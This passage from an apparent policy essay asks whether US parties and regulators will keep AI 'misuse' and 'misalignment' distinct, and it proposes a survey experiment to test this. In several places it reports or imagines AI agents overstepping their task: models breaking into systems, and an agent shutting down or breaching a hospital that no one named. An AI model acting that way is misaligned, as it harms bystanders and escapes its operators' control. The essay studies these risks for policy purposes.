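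It is also plausible that the parties would take the opposite sides, and laboratory safety provides a precedent. At a hearing before the pandemic on lapses in federal laboratories, a Democrat shared a Republican colleague's alarm. After the first COVID-19 cases appeared near a virology institute in Wuhan, the possibility of a laboratory leak quickly became a partisan issue, according to Undark (2022). Republicans took up the risk of an accident, partly because it involved China and scientists whom many of them distrusted. The biodefence specialist Gregory Koblentz, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said that biosafety wins few votes "unless you can tie it to some higher partisan issue".

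Republicans could treat misalignment in the same way, as the work of arrogant Californian engineers who have lost control of their creation. The right already has people who could make this argument. In February, Kagan-Kans argued in *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) that the left had abandoned the debate about AI's long-term effects to the right. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a commentary from the conservative think tank AEI, holds that the US could slow down without losing its lead if China also restrains itself. Democrats could concentrate on misuse by the powerful, such as government surveillance, or on fraud and deepfakes.

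Trump's position makes the first assignment more likely for now, but the evidence for either is weak. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 17 percent of Trump voters and 17 percent of Harris voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. In California, the two state parties took opposite sides on labels for GM food without creating a partisan gap among voters. Politicians may also talk about neither risk. In *The AI Race America Needs to Win*, the Democratic senator Kelly (2026) accepts the language of a race but says the finish line must be economic opportunity for all Americans.

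### Who pays

A rule like the SAFE AI Act's, which would make developers liable for unintended actions, would give both sides in a lawsuit a reason to argue about how to classify the harm. Suppose a criminal tricks a model into attacking a hospital. The developer would call this misuse by a customer, while the hospital would say the model was defective because it should have refused.

Nuclear waste is the closest precedent. The Energy Department owned the waste, interpreted the definition of "high-level" and expected to save money by narrowing it. AI developers would be in a similar position, since they hold the records of what a model did and employ many of the specialists who can interpret them. Climate attribution is a partial counterexample, because scientists kept their distinctions while lawsuits over climate damage went ahead, although those scientists were not the defendants.

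In September 2026, Anthropic reclassified its models' break-ins as misalignment, which shows that a developer does not always choose the most flattering label. A company that wants a reputation for candour may gain from such an admission, but it might be less willing to make one that could cause it to lose a lawsuit.

Plaintiffs can also avoid the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the attorneys general of eight states have sued OpenAI for allegedly harming minors through ChatGPT. Their lawsuit relies on consumer protection, as an earlier one against Meta did. A court may rule on a claim about an unsafe product without deciding whether the model was misaligned. If more plaintiffs take this route, or if legislators adopt strict liability, there will be much less to gain from reclassifying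 a harm as misuse or misalignment.

### Where a duty depends on the line

The distinction between misuse and misalignment is most likely to last where people have to use it. A company that vets customers to prevent misuse and retrains models to correct misalignment would soon notice if its staff stopped distinguishing between the two. The refuge rules for Bt crops worked in this way. But a duty works only if people can carry it out, and farms and grain stores could not keep StarLink maize, which was meant for animal feed, out of human food. A duty that depends on why a model acted could also fail if people cannot tell why it did.

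Officials can also merge categories that specialists keep apart. In *Biodefense Blind Spot*, Nabi (2026) accuses Washington of confusing pandemics with bioweapons, although a pandemic, unlike a bioweapon, can arise without anyone intending it.

New rules on incident reports could provide an early test. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would make developers report near misses as well as serious incidents. If developers had to state what the user had requested and what the model did beyond that, officials would have to consider the cause of every case, which they could ignore if the reports covered only damage. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) considers strong AI legislation much more likely after the Democratic victory, so such reports could be required before the 2028 election, although Trump could still veto a bill.

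### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Toxicologists and climate scientists broadly agreed on their categories before politicians took an interest, but AI specialists were already disputing theirs. A politician can therefore find a respectable expert to support almost any definition, which makes it easier to merge misuse and misalignment. If the distinction does become less clear, it will also be harder to attribute that to politics. Agreement among experts would help preserve the distinction, but it might not be enough. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* points out that many Americans became more sceptical about climate change while scientists were becoming more certain.

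AI systems also change much faster than the law. In Anthropic's simulation of one break-in, two newer models behaved much less harmfully than Mythos 5. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, when developers might have replaced the models that prompted it. This weakens the prediction that legal duties will preserve the distinction between misuse and misalignment, especially if a duty names a particular test. The question of who wanted the harm should stay useful longer than a list of dangerous abilities, because people can ask it about any model.

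A single event can involve both risks. A criminal might tell an AI agent to steal one company's files, and the agent might go on to shut down a hospital that he never mentioned. The theft is misuse and the shutdown looks like misalignment. If officials can choose only one category, their report will omit the other risk, so a good incident form would let them record both.

Finally, some of those who define these risks also fund election campaigns. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to the network that favours light regulation, while Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the rival network. Merck's support for Governor Perry is a partial precedent, but Merck did not write the definition of an adverse reaction, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both publish frameworks that determine which dangers they test for. Voters who learn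 about the donations may reasonably distrust the companies' definitions, even if the definitions are sound.

Both networks support candidates from both parties, and their money could slow re-sorting as long as they keep doing so. But in 2026, the Democrats backed by the Anthropic-funded network won and its Republicans mostly lost, which might lead donors to concentrate on one party. A Democratic wave could explain those results even if AI money had no effect.

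### An experiment

A survey experiment could distinguish merging from re-sorting, but existing measures often cannot because they combine different dangers. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), for example, uses a four-item scale of perceived AI risk that covers job losses, loss of control, military escalation and threats to humanity. People's answers to the four items tend to rise and fall together, which makes the scale statistically reliable, but combining the answers hides any distinction people draw between these dangers.

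Large experiments on attitudes to AI are feasible, but the two described here did not test whether people separate misuse from misalignment. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues studied how 6,000 respondents weigh AI's economic costs and benefits. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a Social Change Lab trial that compared how far different AI harms made 3,467 British adults willing to act. Human extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100.

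A suitable design would recruit 5,000 Democrats and 5,000 Republicans and proceed as follows:

1. **Party cue.** Each person reads one of five short texts, chosen at random. In the first, a Republican senator warns about criminals and China using AI, and a Democratic senator warns about AI escaping its developers' control. The second swaps the senators. In the third, both warn about "dangerous AI" without explaining it. In the fourth, the Democrat gives that warning and the Republican dismisses it. The last text has nothing to do with AI.
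2. **Incident.** Everyone then reads that an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and copied patients' records. Half read that a customer had ordered the break-in. The others read that the customer had asked only for a comparison of suppliers' prices, and that neither he nor the developer wanted the break-in. All other details are the same.
3. **Remedy.** The main question asks which step would do more to prevent another such incident, closing the customer's account or retraining the AI.
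4. **Priority.** A second question asks how important it is for the government to prevent incidents of this kind.

People could read the other incident afterwards, but the main analysis should use only their first answers, since seeing both incidents would draw attention to the difference between them. With 500 people from each party in every combination of text and incident, the gap between the parties on one incident would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

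| Prediction | Expected answers on the remedy | Expected answers on priority |
|---|---|---|
| The distinction survives | Many more people would close the account when the customer ordered the break-in, whatever text they read | The parties differ by about the same amount on both incidents, whatever text people read |
| Merging | That difference shrinks in both parties after the shared warning about "dangerous AI" | Both incidents get similar answers |
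| A different danger for each party | The difference may remain | Each party gives priority to the danger its own senator named, and the pattern reverses when the senators swap |
| Absorption into existing divisions | The difference shrinks when only the Democrat gives the warning | Democrats give both incidents higher priority than Republicans do |

Suppose that 70 percent of people who read the unrelated text would close the account in the ordered break-in and 30 percent would in the other, a difference of 40 points. If the figures were 55 and 45 percent after the shared warning, the difference would fall to 10 points, which would be strong evidence of merging. If the difference was near zero even after the unrelated text, people did not distinguish the two cases to begin with, as may have been true of GM crops.

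Swapping the senators would also help explain any re-sorting. If Republicans accepted their own senator's warning about loss of control as readily as one about China, then which party worries about which risk would depend mainly on what leaders chose to say. If they resisted it, their existing values would probably matter more. In the HPV experiment, disagreement about the vaccine disappeared when the experts swapped sides, which suggests that the speaker can matter a lot.

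The senators would have to be fictional, and researchers should tell participants so afterwards. A single text has much less influence than years of campaigning, and some participants will already know Trump's view. If researchers repeated the version with the unrelated text every year on new samples, they would see whether public opinion was moving in any of the predicted directions.
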